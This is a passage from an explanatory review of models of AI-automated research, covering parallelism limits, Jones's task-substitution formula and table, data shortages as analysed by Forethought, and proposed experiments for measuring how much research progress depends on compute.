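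Progress then depends on how fast companies improve their ability to use many researchers at once. If this ability grows at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual conclusions about acceleration hold. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, progress still accelerates, though less sharply. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell has no estimate of which case is most likely and notes that hardly anyone has studied the question.

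### Tasks that AI can't do

Full automation might also arrive slowly, leaving people to do whatever AI systems can't. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) treats research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. In the paper's model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include instruments as well as AI. Progress depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the research as a whole.

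With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, his formula for the rate of progress becomes

speed-up = 1 / [m/√C + (1 − m)]²

where m is the share of tasks that machines do and C is how much more work they do per dollar than people. It gives these results:

| Machines' advantage per dollar, C | Machines do half the tasks | Machines do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 28 |
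| Unlimited | 4 | 100 |

Automating more tasks can speed up progress far more than improving machines at the tasks they already do. Jones shows that a small percentage increase in machines' productivity speeds up progress by that percentage multiplied by machines' share of research spending. That share shrinks as machines improve, because the laboratory moves money to the tasks that still need people. When machines do half the tasks at a 100-fold advantage over people, they account for 9% of spending, so a further 1% improvement speeds up progress by 0.09%.

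Moving money also explains why unlimited machine ability at half the tasks gives a 4-fold speed-up here, compared with 2-fold in the earlier example. The laboratory uses its savings to hire twice as many people for the other half. If the slow tasks need chips that nobody can buy, the savings don't help and the limit falls back to 2-fold.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies a similar model to AI research with a fixed number of people and chips. For progress to keep accelerating, AI systems must take over more of the tasks and become more efficient, both at a fast enough rate. Without efficiency gains, taking on more tasks leaves less computing power for each one. Each condition requires a return above 1. The estimated returns are 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

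Progress accelerated in 49% of the paper's simulations, including 85% of those in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth but none in the slowest fifth. The model covers only the compute used to run AI systems as researchers. It leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or larger training runs, so acceleration should be less likely if either shortage is a serious limit.

### Data as another input

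Better training data accounts for much of the past improvement on benchmarks, so a shortage of it could slow research even if compute were not a constraint. In a September 2026 analysis, Forethought distinguishes three kinds of shortage: too little of the kind of data developers already have, data that isn't good enough, and no data at all for some skills.

Forethought considers a shortage of data the least serious data problem, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment and better methods need less of it. Data quality should become a problem once AI systems need better examples than people can provide. Gaps in the skills the data covers could matter earlier. Developers have plenty of code but few records of how good researchers choose what to try, and training on other tasks may not teach this. Forethought accepts that such gaps could significantly delay the automation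 of AI research.

Once AI systems match human researchers, Forethought expects data problems to slow progress without preventing acceleration. If successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and poor data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each is still faster than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data more than doubled the total time. It is more worried that scale-dependent methods could halve r. It says this could very plausibly prevent acceleration, but counts it as a limit on compute.

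The argument depends on the slowdown being about the same at every stage, and Forethought has no measurements to show this. If each improvement in data above the human level is harder than the last, that has the same effect as a lower r. Beren Millidge expects broad, expert-quality data to take a long time to build, which lends this some support. Cunningham and colleagues also count the dependence on data among the best arguments against acceleration, though they think AI systems could help build training environments. They note that a shortage of data for practical skills could make general abilities lag even while measured efficiency rose sharply.

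### Experiments that would decide the matter

A laboratory could measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, by giving matched research teams the same problem and deadline but different compute budgets. The budgets would have to differ widely. With equal weights on compute and labor in the production function, a team with half the usual compute would produce 67% of the usual output if σ is 0.5, 71% if it is 1, and 73% if it is 2. Ordinary differences between teams would hide gaps that small. With a tenth of the compute, the figures are 18%, 32% and 43%. The laboratory would also have to estimate the weights, so it would need to test several budgets and team sizes.

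Cunningham and colleagues propose assigning both labour and compute to teams at random. They note that this would be expensive, and suggest replacing some or all of the people with AI agents. Agents would also allow much larger differences in labour between teams. But METR's agents stopped making progress on NanoGPT after a few thousand dollars' worth of work, so a test with similar agents might measure how quickly they run out of ideas rather than how much their progress depends on compute. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Questions about tenfold changes would be more informative, if managers could answer them reliably.

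To learn whether gains depend on larger training runs, the laboratory would have to retrain models with each team's methods at several larger compute budgets. If the teams with little compute found equally good methods, their gains should persist as the models grow. If their gains shrank while those of the teams with more compute increased, a halt in compute growth would make it harder to discover good methods as well as to use them.

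To measure the limit on parallel work, Trammell suggests a different experiment, in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed period. Researchers could find the group size at which additional agents begin to repeat each other's work, then rerun the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes. Each group would need enough chips to test its ideas. Otherwise, researchers could not tell a shortage of compute from a failure to work together.
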